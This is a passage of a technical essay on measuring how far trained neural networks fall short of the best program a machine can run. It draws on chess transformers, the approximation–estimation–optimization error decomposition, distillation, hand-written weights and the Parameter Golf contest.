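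Tools can change $l_{\text{opt}}$ even more. Suppose a language model can call a chess engine. A program that sends each position to the engine and plays the move it returns would play extremely well. A model that plays well unaided but ignores the engine could therefore have a larger shortfall than one that understands little chess but copies the engine's moves. Anyone judging such a system therefore has to state which tools were available.

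### Chess with and without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes transformers trained to play chess without explicit search. The training positions came from 10 million games on the website Lichess. The chess engine Stockfish 16, which examines many possible continuations, spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move to estimate the chance of winning after it. The transformers learned to predict these estimates from the position and the move alone. To choose a move, the agent runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in all, and plays the move with the highest predicted value.

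Ruoss and colleagues had their agents play a tournament against other engines and tested all of them on 10,000 chess puzzles. In the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 0.91 points a game.

| Agent | Search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
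| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero learned by playing against themselves. In each simulation they follow one line of play and use a network to evaluate the position it leads to.

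Stockfish's 636-point lead over the transformer corresponds to an expected score of about 0.975, but the agents had unequal computing resources, so the lead does not measure the shortfall on any particular chip. AlphaZero allows a fairer comparison. Its convolutional network has 27.6 million parameters and applies most of them at each of the 64 squares. At two operations per use of a parameter, 400 evaluations take roughly 1.4 trillion operations. The transformer processes 79 tokens for each of about 30 moves, which takes roughly 1.3 trillion. With about the same amount of arithmetic, AlphaZero is 171 points ahead of the transformer, even though its value network without search is 307 points behind. A weaker network with search can therefore be the better use of a chip. The comparison is still rough, because AlphaZero also sees the history of the game, while the transformer sees little more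 than the current position.

Ruoss and colleagues say their networks are too slow to be practical and would do poorly in computer tournaments that limit computation. Engines that search still win those tournaments. Chessdom's *stockfish claims its 19th tcec title defeating reckless in the superfinal* reports Stockfish's twelfth season title in a row at the Top Chess Engine Championship.

The chip could run better programs even without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes transformers adapted to chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that those of similar size beat their own networks with fewer operations. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one of the Leela team's networks, BT4, which plays at grandmaster level and chooses each move in a single forward pass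 over 64 tokens. Ruoss's agent processes about 2,370 tokens per move, 37 times as many, in a network of similar depth and width.

So the 270-million-parameter transformer has a substantial shortfall if the chip is the machine. Its shortfall within its own architecture is unknown, except that it is at most 4.6 percentage points on the puzzles. There is no such limit for whole games, where the best weights for this architecture might be rated 20 or 300 Elo points higher than the trained network.

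The agent that played on Lichess also relied on ordinary code. The network's input does not include earlier positions, so the code checked whether a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. In clearly won positions, the network sometimes switched aimlessly between winning plans. If it gave each of the top five moves a winning chance above 99 percent, the code used Stockfish to confirm this and then played the one Stockfish rated highest. If the weights are the program, all of this code, including Stockfish, is part of the machine.

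The agent's rating on Lichess was 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs may punish the agent's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes a rating of 3652 for Stockfish from a list of computer engines. Subtracting 2895 from that figure would be wrong because, as *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate* (2026) explains, an Elo rating has meaning only within the community of players that produced it.

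### Chess in 64 kilobytes

The best program also depends on the size of the machine. In November 2024 the International Chess Federation (FIDE) and Google announced the Efficient Chess AI Challenge, a contest for programs that play well with little computing power and memory. Entries were rated on their games against one another.

Chess programmers discussed the contest's rules in *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge*, a forum thread that Pope (2024) started. They summarized the limits as a 64-kilobyte program, 5 megabytes of working memory and one processor core. They disagreed about the time allowed: one gave it as 10 seconds for every move, another as 10 seconds plus a 0.1-second delay per move. They also had to decide what counted as part of the machine. Richard Delorme took the 64 kilobytes to mean compressed source code, and thought the memory limit did not count memory used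 by Python and the contest's own software. On this reading, the tools that unpack and compile the code belong to the machine, and the program can be much larger than 64 kilobytes once it runs.

The 270-million-parameter transformer is not in this program space. It would need 270 megabytes at one byte per parameter, 54 times the memory limit, and about 34 megabytes even at one bit per parameter. H. G. Muller predicted in the thread that only conventional engines could win. Muller meant programs that combine a handwritten formula for scoring positions with alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

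A small neural network can still fit. The developer's page for *sable chess net* describes a 30,512-byte network that scores positions for a chess engine that uses search. With the usual 768 inputs, one for each combination of piece, colour and square, a network of this size made the engine 165 Elo points weaker than the handwritten formula it replaced. The developer tried layers of 16 to 128 units, concluded that size was not the problem, and changed the inputs. Even with the best possible weights, the 768-input network could have been a poor use of 30 kilobytes.

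### Counting the cost of training

Ruoss and colleagues trained their transformer for 10 million steps on batches of 4,096 examples. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about $5 \times 10^{21}$ operations. The network could choose four billion moves, or play roughly 100 million games, with the same number of operations. Producing the training data would have taken a single copy of Stockfish another 8,864 days.

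The best choice under a combined budget depends on how much the program will be used. If its owner wants a thousand games, training is almost the entire cost, and a cheaper network or a conventional engine may be a better purchase. The cost of each move matters more if the owner wants billions of games. The best choice also depends on which training methods people know, because a faster method brings better programs within the budget, even though $l_{\text{opt}}$ for the chip stays the same.

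Russell and Subramanian leave out the resources used in offline learning, and Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, separate the resources needed to find a program from those needed to run it. This is the right choice for asking whether a better program exists for the machine, but judging whether the training money was well spent requires counting both.

### The machine as a hypothesis

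Cognitive scientists have no specification for the human mind like the one engineers have for a chip, so Lewis and colleagues treat the machine as a hypothesis to test. They specify a machine, a utility function and a distribution of environments, compute the bounded-optimal program without using human data, and then compare its behaviour with that of people. A good match counts as evidence for the machine they assumed.

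In one example from Lewis and colleagues, people respond aloud to the pitch of a tone and press a button in response to a visual pattern. They earn more for fast answers and lose points if they respond in the wrong order. People are slower at the second task when the two overlap, and many psychologists took this as a sign that the mind selects only one response at a time. Lewis and colleagues describe a comparison of two machines, one with this restriction and one that can select several responses at once. Timing varies randomly on both machines, so the best program for each sometimes delays the second response to keep the order right. Both programs reproduce the slowdown, so the slowdown alone doesn't show whether the mind has this restriction. But the machine that selects one response at a time predicted people's response times more accurately.

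Another example is an eye-movement task in which people look along a row of six four-letter strings and decide whether all of them are words. A program for this task consists of two thresholds, one for how sure to be before moving the eyes to the next string and one for how sure to be before answering. Lewis and colleagues computed the best thresholds for four machines with different delays in the eyes and brain. The machine with all the delays came closest to the times people spent looking at each string. The machine with none did worst, even when each machine had the noise level that suited it best.

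In this method, the researchers assume that the program is optimal and draw conclusions about the machine. Someone judging a trained network usually knows the machine and wants to find out whether the program is near the best. The same behaviour can't be used to infer both, because a bad move may come from a tight limit on the machine or from a poor program. Lewis and colleagues accept that a different machine might have matched the human data equally well. Someone judging a network may also be tempted to shrink the program space after a disappointing result until the network looks optimal. They can avoid this by specifying the machine before seeing the score.

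Engineers can also change a network's limits and see the effect, which is much harder to do with a person. Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of a small version of their transformer while keeping the number of parameters constant, so that deeper networks were narrower. It solved 54.7 percent of the puzzles with 2 layers, 40.5 percent with 4, 79.5 percent with 8, 81.3 percent with 16, and 79.5 percent with 32. Depth seems to have limited the shallowest network but not those with 16 layers or more. A shortage of depth cannot explain why the network with 4 layers did worse than the one with 2, and training may have found unusually poor weights for it.

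## Splitting the loss into approximation, estimation and optimization error

Ruoss's four-layer chess network may have done badly because training happened to find poor weights. A network can also do badly because its architecture can't do better with any weights, or because the training examples led it to the wrong program. Longer training can't fix a weak architecture and helps little with misleading examples. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2008) introduced the usual way to separate these causes, which is to split a learner's loss into three terms. Petersen and Zech's textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2025) is still organized around the same three terms.

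### Three errors

Let $R(f)$ be the expected loss of a predictor $f$ on new inputs from the training distribution, and $R_n(f)$ its average loss on the $n$ training examples. Bottou and Bousquet compare four predictors:

- $f^*$ has the lowest expected loss of all predictors.
- $f_{\mathcal{F}}$ has the lowest expected loss within the family $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the learner can represent.
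- $f_n$ has the lowest loss on the training examples within $\mathcal{F}$.
- $\tilde{f}_n$ is the predictor that training actually returns. Its loss on the training examples is within some tolerance $\rho$ of the loss of $f_n$.

The loss in excess of the ideal is then a sum of three differences:

$$R(\tilde{f}_n) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal{F}}) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f_{\mathcal{F}})}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde{f}_n) - R(f_n)}_{\text{optimization error}}$$

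Bottou and Bousquet average each term over all the training sets that the learner might have drawn.

To translate this into the terms of bounded optimality, take the family $\mathcal{F}$ to be the program space and the value of a program to be minus its expected loss. The predictor $f_{\mathcal{F}}$ is then $l_{\text{opt}}$. Approximation error separates the ideal agent from $l_{\text{opt}}$, so it is a limit of the machine and no failure of learning. The shortfall is the sum of the other two:

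$$V(l_{\text{opt}}) - V(l) = \text{estimation error} + \text{optimization error}$$

A badly chosen architecture therefore adds to the approximation error if the architecture is the machine, and to the shortfall if the chip is.

### A machine with room for two answers

Suppose a machine receives one of four inputs, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It can store the right answers to two of them and fails on the rest. The learner sees ten examples, in which input 1 appears four times, input 2 twice, input 3 three times and input 4 once. It starts to fill the machine's memory with answers to the inputs that appeared most often, but stops after one entry.

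| Program | Answers stored | Score on the sample | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bounded-optimal | 1, 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Best on the sample | 1, 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Found by the search | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The approximation error is $1.0 - 0.7 = 0.3$, the estimation error is $0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$, and the optimization error is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. The last two add up to the shortfall of 0.3. More data would make the misleading sample less likely. Input 3 appears more often than input 2 in about a quarter of samples of ten, but only about 7 percent of samples of a hundred. Finishing the search would gain 0.2 even with the misleading sample.

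The optimization error can also be negative. If the search had stopped with inputs 1 and 2 in memory, it would have missed the best score on the sample by 0.1 but found the bounded-optimal program. The optimization error of $-0.1$ would then cancel the estimation error, leaving the loss at $l_{\text{opt}}$.

An agent with a larger shortfall can still be the better agent. On a larger machine with room for three answers, the best program scores 0.9, so a learner that stores the answers to inputs 1, 2 and 4 and scores 0.8 has a shortfall of 0.1. The best program on the smaller machine has no shortfall but scores only 0.7.

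### Trading one error for another

Bottou and Bousquet treat learning as a choice of three things: the family $\mathcal{F}$, the tolerance $\rho$ and the number of examples $n$. The learner wants the lowest total error, but has a limited supply of examples and a limited training time:

$$\min_{\mathcal{F},\, \rho,\, n} \; \text{total error} \quad \text{subject to} \quad n \leq n_{\max}, \quad T(\mathcal{F}, \rho, n) \leq T_{\max}$$

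A larger family usually lowers the approximation error, but it raises the estimation error and makes training slower. More examples lower the estimation error but also take more time. A looser tolerance saves time but raises the optimization error.

*Small-scale learning* is limited by the number of examples. The learner has enough time to make $\rho$ arbitrarily small, so only approximation and estimation error matter. When time is the limit instead, as in *large-scale learning*, the learner may do better by optimizing less precisely and using the time saved to process more examples.

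Full gradient descent uses all $n$ examples for each step. Stochastic gradient descent uses one example chosen at random, so each step takes little compute but is noisy. For losses with a single minimum, the number of steps needed to reach a tolerance $\rho$ grows with $\log(1/\rho)$ for the full method, and with $1/\rho$ for the stochastic method, where it hardly depends on $n$. With a million examples and all constants set to 1, the full method processes about 6.9 million examples to reach a tolerance of $10^{-3}$, while the stochastic method processes 1,000. For a tolerance of $10^{-9}$, the full method needs about 21 million and the stochastic method a billion.

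The extra digits are worth little, because the training loss is only an estimate of the expected loss. For a model with $d$ parameters that enter linearly, a simple bound is

$$\text{estimation error} + \text{optimization error} \leq c\left(\rho + \sqrt{d/n}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant. If the square root is 0.01, tightening $\rho$ from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-9}$ lowers the bracket only from 0.011 to 0.010. Using four times as many examples would lower it to 0.006, even at the looser tolerance.

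In an expanded version of the paper, *The Tradeoffs of Large-Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet tested this on 781,265 news stories. A linear model had to decide whether each story belonged to a certain category. They measured the error on 23,149 other stories:

| Training loss | Optimizer | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | SVMLight | 23,642 s | 6.02% |
| Hinge | SVMPerf | 66 s | 6.03% |
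| Hinge | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.4 s | 6.02% |
| Logistic | TRON, tolerance 0.01 | 30 s | 5.68% |
| Logistic | TRON, tolerance 0.001 | 44 s | 5.70% |
| Logistic | Stochastic gradient descent | 2.3 s | 5.66% |

TRON can find the minimum to ten digits in under a minute, which stochastic gradient descent cannot do. But the test loss stops improving long before TRON reaches that precision. Test errors within each group differ by a few stories, so the advantage of stochastic gradient descent is its speed. Given one second, another precise method did much better when trained on a random 30,000 stories than on the full set. Stochastic gradient descent on the full set reached the same test loss much sooner, without anyone having to guess the right subset size.

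These models are linear, and their training losses have no poor local minima where a search could get stuck. The results explain why a rough search can be good enough, but they don't show that a rough search through a deep network's weights ends near the best ones.

### When many programs fit the data perfectly

Bottou and Bousquet conclude that in small-scale learning, where the optimization error can be made negligible, the choice of optimizer does not affect performance on new data. This conclusion depends on their simplifying assumption that exactly one predictor is best on the sample, which does not hold for many neural networks.

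A network is *overparameterized* if it has more parameters than numbers to fit (one for each output on each training example). *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the parameter settings with zero training loss then typically form a continuous surface. For example, a network with a million parameters and ten outputs, trained on 50,000 examples, has 500,000 numbers to fit, so the surface has 1,000,000 − 500,000 = 500,000 dimensions. Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, point out that these solutions perform differently on new data and that the training algorithm determines which one training reaches.

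The four-input machine shows what this does to the decomposition. Suppose the sample consists of three examples, all of them input 1. Every pair that includes input 1 is then perfect on the sample. If the search returns inputs 1 and 3, the two errors depend on which of the tied pairs counts as $f_n$:

| Pair taken as $f_n$ | Estimation error | Optimization error | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
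| 1, 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1, 4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The shortfall is the same in every row, so it is still well defined, and only its division between data and search has become arbitrary.

Gradient descent systematically favours some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Take a linear model with two weights, both starting at zero, and one training example with inputs 1 and 1 and the correct answer 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it. The loss always has the same slope for both weights, so they rise together and end at 1 and 1, the solution with the smallest sum of squares. On a new example with inputs 1 and 0, this solution predicts 1, while weights of 5 and −3, which also fit the training example, predict 5. A preference like this that isn't written into the loss is called an *implicit bias*. According to *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm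 Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026), the suggestion that training also favours small weights in deep overparameterized networks is fairly recent.

The bias can make a large difference. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, studied linear classifiers that label every training example correctly. They proved that when there are few examples relative to parameters, all but an exponentially small fraction of these classifiers have nearly the same error on new data. In simulations with 3,000 parameters and up to about 3,000 examples, gradient descent beat the typical classifier at every sample size. A calculation based on one of these classifiers chosen at random would therefore overstate the loss from training on a finite sample.

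Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney argued earlier that good classifiers are abundant among those that fit the training data perfectly. Chen and El Alaoui trace the disagreement to an assumption that holds only when the two classes are very far apart compared with the noise. They also find that the advantage of gradient descent vanishes as the number of examples per parameter grows. Their proofs are for linear classifiers, so the size of the effect in deep networks is still unknown.

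A language model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens is not overparameterized by this count. But if it sees almost every token only once, the distinction between estimation and optimization error becomes less clear for another reason. Each step follows a noisy estimate of the slope of the expected loss itself, and training may end without coming close to $f_n$. It is hard to tell whether the remaining loss comes from too few examples or too few steps, because each new step brings new examples.

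### Why the size of the program space says little

Overparameterization also weakens the standard bounds on estimation error, which depend on the number of parameters. When a network has far more parameters than examples, these bounds can exceed the largest possible loss. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, review newer bounds that depend on the size of the weights instead. In one illustration, they trained networks to solve a differential equation with a known solution, using 16,896 sample points. From the smallest network to the largest, the number of parameters rose from 337 to 264,705, but a measure of the overall size of the weights grew less than fourfold, and the typical error fell from 1.34 to 0.10 percent.

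So parameter counts can greatly exaggerate how freely a trained network varies. But the bounds require a limit on the weights that holds for every candidate network, and the experiment measured only the networks that training found. A limit on the weights also shrinks the program space, but the shortfall is still measured against the best program the machine can run, even if that program's weights exceed the limit.

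### Measuring the terms

According to *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2018), training deep networks to global optimality is intractable. Engineers therefore don't usually know $f_n$ and cannot calculate the estimation and optimization errors separately. They can measure the gap between the loss on the training data and the loss on held-out test data, but this gap can differ from the estimation error. In the four-input example, the program that stores only input 1 has a loss of 0.4 on the sample and a true loss of 0.4. The gap is zero, but the estimation error is 0.1 and the shortfall is 0.3. A small gap between training and test loss is therefore not evidence of bounded optimality.

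Other three-way splits can hide the shortfall altogether. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes one that first removes the limits of the search, then those of the architecture, and finally those of the sample. In the table of four programs, the first step raises the score from 0.4 to 0.6. The second adds unlimited memory and raises it to 1.0, because all four inputs appear in the sample, and more data then adds nothing. The terms are 0.2, 0.4 and 0, and none of them uses $l_{\text{opt}}$, which scores 0.7. A judge therefore has to check which programs published error terms compare before using them.

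Most analyses avoid the unknown $f_n$ by assuming that the optimization error is zero. Jiao and colleagues present proofs that instead compare the trained network with one that the theorist constructs from the target function. These proofs work if the two networks have similar training losses, even if neither network is the best on the sample. They bound the total excess loss, and therefore also the shortfall, because approximation error is never negative.

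So far these complete proofs apply only to special designs, mainly a weighted sum of many small networks that share no weights. With many random starting points, some of the small networks begin close to what the construction needs. After each step, the algorithm moves the weights back if they are too far from their starting values. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead analyzes ordinary deep networks by comparing their training with gradient descent on an idealized, infinitely wide network. Training changes only how the idealized network combines fixed features, whereas practical networks also learn new features.

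For language models, Jiao and colleagues leave the error from imperfect training as an unknown in the formula. They describe conditions under which the approximation error disappears, but the construction needs a transformer whose width grows like $V^{n+1}$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $n$ is the text length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of ten tokens, that is about $5 \times 10^{51}$. At present, evidence about a language model's shortfall has to come from comparing it with other programs that could run on the same machine.

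## Looking for a better program on the same machine

A judge who finds a better program $l'$ for the same machine has a lower bound on the shortfall:

$$V(l_{\text{opt}}) - V(l) \;\geq\; V(l') - V(l)$$

It doesn't matter who found $l'$, how they found it or what resources the search used. If the architecture is the machine, $l'$ has to be another setting of the same weights.

The values in the formula are expectations, and a test only estimates them. Suppose one network solves 560 of 1,000 test problems and another solves 530. The gap is 3 percentage points, but its standard error is about 2.2 points, so it could easily be due to luck. Choosing the best of many candidates by test score also exaggerates the gap, because the winner tends to be one of the luckier ones. Testing the winner again on fresh problems removes that bias.

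### What a failed search is worth

A search that finds no better program gives no upper bound on how well the best program could perform. It is evidence against a better program only to the extent that it would have found one if one existed. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that better weights exist, and that a training run would find them one time in ten if they did. After one failed run, the chance that they exist is still 47 percent. Ten independent failures would lower it to 26 percent, but runs of the same method are hardly independent. If gradient descent can't reach the better weights from any of the usual starting points, even a thousand runs will fail.

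Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a leaderboard for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 percent accuracy. The first two trained entries, built by coding agents, had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Several researchers then saw accuracy drop sharply at about 800 parameters. The trained record later fell to 62 parameters, with no errors on the test, and one entrant set the weights of a 10-parameter transformer by hand. Entrants also changed the architecture, mostly by making parts of the network share weights, so these results don't bound how far any one network fell short of the best weights it could have had. But the apparent limit at 800 clearly came from the methods people had tried by then.

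### Training for longer

The simplest way to look for better weights is to keep training. An example comes from Parameter Golf, a contest for small language models that the AI company OpenAI held from March 18 to April 30, 2026. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the training code and weights together had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 graphics chips. The score was the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of unseen web text using the model's predictions, so lower was better.

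OpenAI supplied a nine-layer baseline network. A guide to the contest on Mintlify, a site for technical documentation, also lists a four-hour run of the same network:

| Training time | Tokens read | Score before rounding | Score after rounding weights to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7.2 billion | 1.2172 | 1.2244 |
| 4 hours | 172.7 billion | 1.1749 | 1.2074 |

The ten-minute network therefore had a shortfall of at least 0.042 bits per byte before rounding, or about 5,300 bytes out of 152,000 on a megabyte of text. The contest scored the rounded weights, and on a machine that stores only 8-bit weights, the shortfall was at least 0.017. Rounding added 0.033 bits per byte to the four-hour network's score but only 0.007 to the ten-minute network's. The extra training may have put useful information into the digits that rounding removes.

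The Mintlify guide overstates the four-hour result by calling it the architecture's performance ceiling. The run stopped after 329,430 of its 500,000 planned steps. Even a finished run would show only how well the architecture can perform with one training method.

Developers often train small networks on much more than the compute-optimal amount of data, because a small network takes less compute to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) cites Llama-2-7B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and Gemma-7B, which was trained on 6 trillion. These figures come to about 290 and 860 tokens per parameter, while the usual recommendation for compute-optimal training is about 20. A network trained on only 20 tokens per parameter can therefore have a substantial shortfall even if that was a good use of its training compute.

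### Learning from a larger network

In *distillation*, a small network, the student, learns from the outputs of another network, the teacher, which is usually larger. In ordinary training, the student learns only from the token that came next. A teacher might give "mat" a probability of 0.4, "sofa" 0.2 and "floor" 0.1, and the student learns to match these probabilities. Only the student has to run on the machine, so the teacher can be any size.

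In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They compared distilled students with networks of the same size trained directly on text. With a modest number of tokens, the distilled students had a lower loss, so the directly trained networks fell short of the best network of their size by at least that difference. With enough tokens or computation, direct training always matched or beat distillation, though larger students needed more computation to reach that point.

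Direct training is also better for someone who wants a single student and would have to train the teacher first. This helps in planning a budget but doesn't affect the lower bound.

In distillation, a teacher's predictions become harder to imitate as it improves, and beyond some point further improvement raises the student's loss. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this *capacity gap* to differences in what the two networks can represent and learn, which depend only partly on size. So a weaker teacher might still help when a very strong one brings no gain.

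Busbridge and colleagues also fit a formula to the losses of directly trained networks with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens:

$$L(N, D) = E + \left( \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \right)^{\gamma}$$

The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. As $D$ grows without limit, the loss approaches $E + (A/N^{\alpha})^{\gamma}$, which the paper describes as the best solution possible for a network of that size. That description is too strong for our purposes, because the formula extrapolates from networks that gradient descent found. It estimates the loss that this kind of training approaches, and the architecture may allow a lower one.

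Small differences between students also call for caution. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports losses of 3.43 and 3.44 for students of 300 million parameters that learned from two different teachers of the same size, and treats the difference as insignificant. That difference would therefore be a poor basis for a bound of 0.01.

### Changing the optimizer or the data

Changing how the network trains can also lead to better weights. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than a hundred training runs, with networks of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a given token tends to fall within a limited stretch of training. Wang adjusted the training data to match when tokens become learnable, which made the validation loss fall 11 percent faster.

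This result is about speed, and the two runs might still end at the same loss. If the adjusted run has a lower loss at some step, the ordinary run's shortfall at that step is at least the difference between the two losses.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, classified 77 records from the contest (METR, 2026). The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026. These records also give no direct lower bound, because every entry aims for the same loss. But they show how much slower a training method can be than the fastest one available, and a slow method with a fixed time limit will usually stop at worse weights.

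### Writing the weights directly

Some of the largest known gaps come from networks whose weights were written directly instead of trained. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) gave language models the source code of 20 unpublished families of puzzle games, with the test levels removed. The models had to write all 57,289 weights of a fixed network without training it, searching over weights or simulating the game. The network then played without their help. After feedback on the visible levels, the best model's networks solved 56 percent of episodes on the test levels. Lehmann also trained the same architecture on the visible levels with several methods, and none solved more than 11 percent.

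The trained networks therefore fell at least 45 percentage points short. Lehmann cautions that the language models could read the rules, while the learners saw only 15 to 30 starting positions per family. This difference matters for explaining the gap but doesn't weaken the bound, because the better weights exist in the same architecture. Training could fit the test levels when the training data included them, so missing information probably explains much of the gap. In the three-way split, that part is estimation error.

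Someone who had seen only the trained networks might have concluded that the architecture was too small for these games. Training can also easily miss the better weights, since random changes as large as the first update in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, removed most of the written networks' success.

In an exploratory test, the language models designed their own networks and wrote the weights. The four strongest models' networks solved 68 to 90 percent of episodes. Lehmann then trained the best model's designs from random starting weights, for up to six hours per run, and they solved 1 percent. But written weights can also be far from optimal if we count the chip, rather than the network, as the machine. Python programs by the same four models solved 97 to 100 percent of episodes and took less time per move than the networks.

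If a network that was written rather than trained is proved perfect, no program can do better, so the shortfall of any trained network with the same architecture is exactly its error rate. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) gave such proofs for several architectures, showing that 12 of 15 networks written by a language model are exact on every input in a stated range. One of them checks 16-digit numbers with the Luhn formula, which catches typing errors in credit card numbers. The $10^{16}$ possible inputs are too many to test one at a time, so the proof follows the 145 internal states that the network can reach as it adds up the digits.

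Another of the networks gives the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399. At first it was wrong on every date, because the language model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5. Correcting that constant made it right on every date. Good weights can therefore be close even when the score is very low.

*Mind The Gap* (2025) uses the term *expressivity-trainability gap* for a difference between a known algorithm and the one a network learns. The two may differ in performance or in method. Only a difference in performance adds to the shortfall, since a network that gets the same answers by another method has the same value.

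Writing good weights by hand requires an algorithm that someone can state, and nobody has one for language in general that competes with training. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) reports that pretrained language models are still more accurate than the hand-written models it tests. The large gaps in puzzle games are therefore weak evidence of how far a language model falls short of the best program for the same machine.

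### Removing weights and bits

*Pruning* sets some of a network's weights to zero, and *quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits. If the score hardly changes after either one, the network has more capacity than it needs for its current score. This doesn't give a lower bound on the shortfall, because the reduced network doesn't score higher than the original. To get a lower bound this way, someone would have to use the spare capacity to raise the score.

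Finding a better program on the same machine may be impossible. One of the exact networks from Bhattacharjee and colleagues checks whether a completed Sudoku grid is valid. Its shortfall is zero, although only 2,674 of its 177,878 weights, or 1.5 percent, are nonzero.

*Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) describes how contestants stored weights in 6 bits instead of 8. This freed about 4 megabytes, which they used to add two layers and widen the existing ones. Rounding a finished network to 6 bits hurt its accuracy, so contestants simulated the rounding during training. Reducing precision further didn't help. Entries with one-bit weights scored 0.071 worse on average than entries without them, and those with three-valued weights scored 0.013 worse.

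*CompressionBench* (2026), which tests how well coding agents compress language models, warns that a model's likelihood can improve slightly while the text it generates gets worse. Anyone judging the effect of compression should therefore measure it with the same score that defines $V$.

### What won Parameter Golf

The baseline scored 1.2244. On OpenAI's final leaderboard, the best entry dated April 30 scored 1.0576, and the overall winner, a late entry OpenAI accepted dated May 1, scored 1.0565. If the machine is defined as anything that fits into a 16-megabyte file, the baseline fell short by at least 0.168 bits per byte, about ten times what four hours of training gained for the baseline network after rounding. As in the chess contest for 64-kilobyte programs, the size limit left contestants free to choose the architecture, and much of the improvement came from programs outside the baseline's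 program space.

The changes fall into four groups:

| What contestants changed | Examples | Can it bound the shortfall of the baseline's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Other optimizers, averaging the weights over many steps, more careful rounding | Yes, if the architecture stays the same |
| Code that runs the network | Overlapping windows of text, training on text already scored | No, the weights get a different machine |
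| Architecture | More layers, running some layers twice, a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens instead of 1,024 | No |
| Additional predictor | Counts of which tokens follow short sequences | No |

Overlapping windows alone improved the score by 0.032 without changing any weights. The original code cut the text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and scored each block separately, so the network had only about 512 earlier tokens of context on average. Contestants moved the window forward by 64 tokens at a time, which gave each scored token at least 960 tokens of context. Paudel and Sheshappanavar note that this takes 16 times as many forward passes, so the improved program can't run on a machine limited to the computation the baseline used.

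The effect of each of the other changes is much harder to measure, because most entries combined several. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the average scores of entries with and without each technique. Across all 1,430 entries with usable scores, those that used GPTQ, a careful rounding method, scored 0.155 better on average than those that didn't. Among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10, those that used it did slightly worse. GPTQ had become standard in strong entries, so the first result mainly reflected the difference between late and early entries.

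One kind of additional predictor kept a clear lead. It counts which tokens follow a given sequence and falls back on shorter sequences when the longer one is rare. Among the strong entries, those with it scored 0.080 better on average. Even this isn't a controlled comparison, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar say that only reruns with one technique switched on or off would show its effect. They also excluded 48 entries that scored below 0.9 because they suspected that the test text had leaked into them, which would invalidate a lower bound.

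For a judge who wants to use these procedures, the table lists what a success and a failure would mean:

| Procedure | If it gives a better score | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training | The original run stopped short of the best weights | This method may have stalled |
| Distillation | The student's architecture allows better weights than direct training found | The teacher may be too weak or too strong, or direct training may have had enough data |
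| New optimizer or data order | The old procedure missed better weights, if the gap remains at the end of training | Other procedures remain untried |
| Written weights | The architecture can do better, and a proof of exactness gives the shortfall itself | Nobody may know a good enough algorithm |
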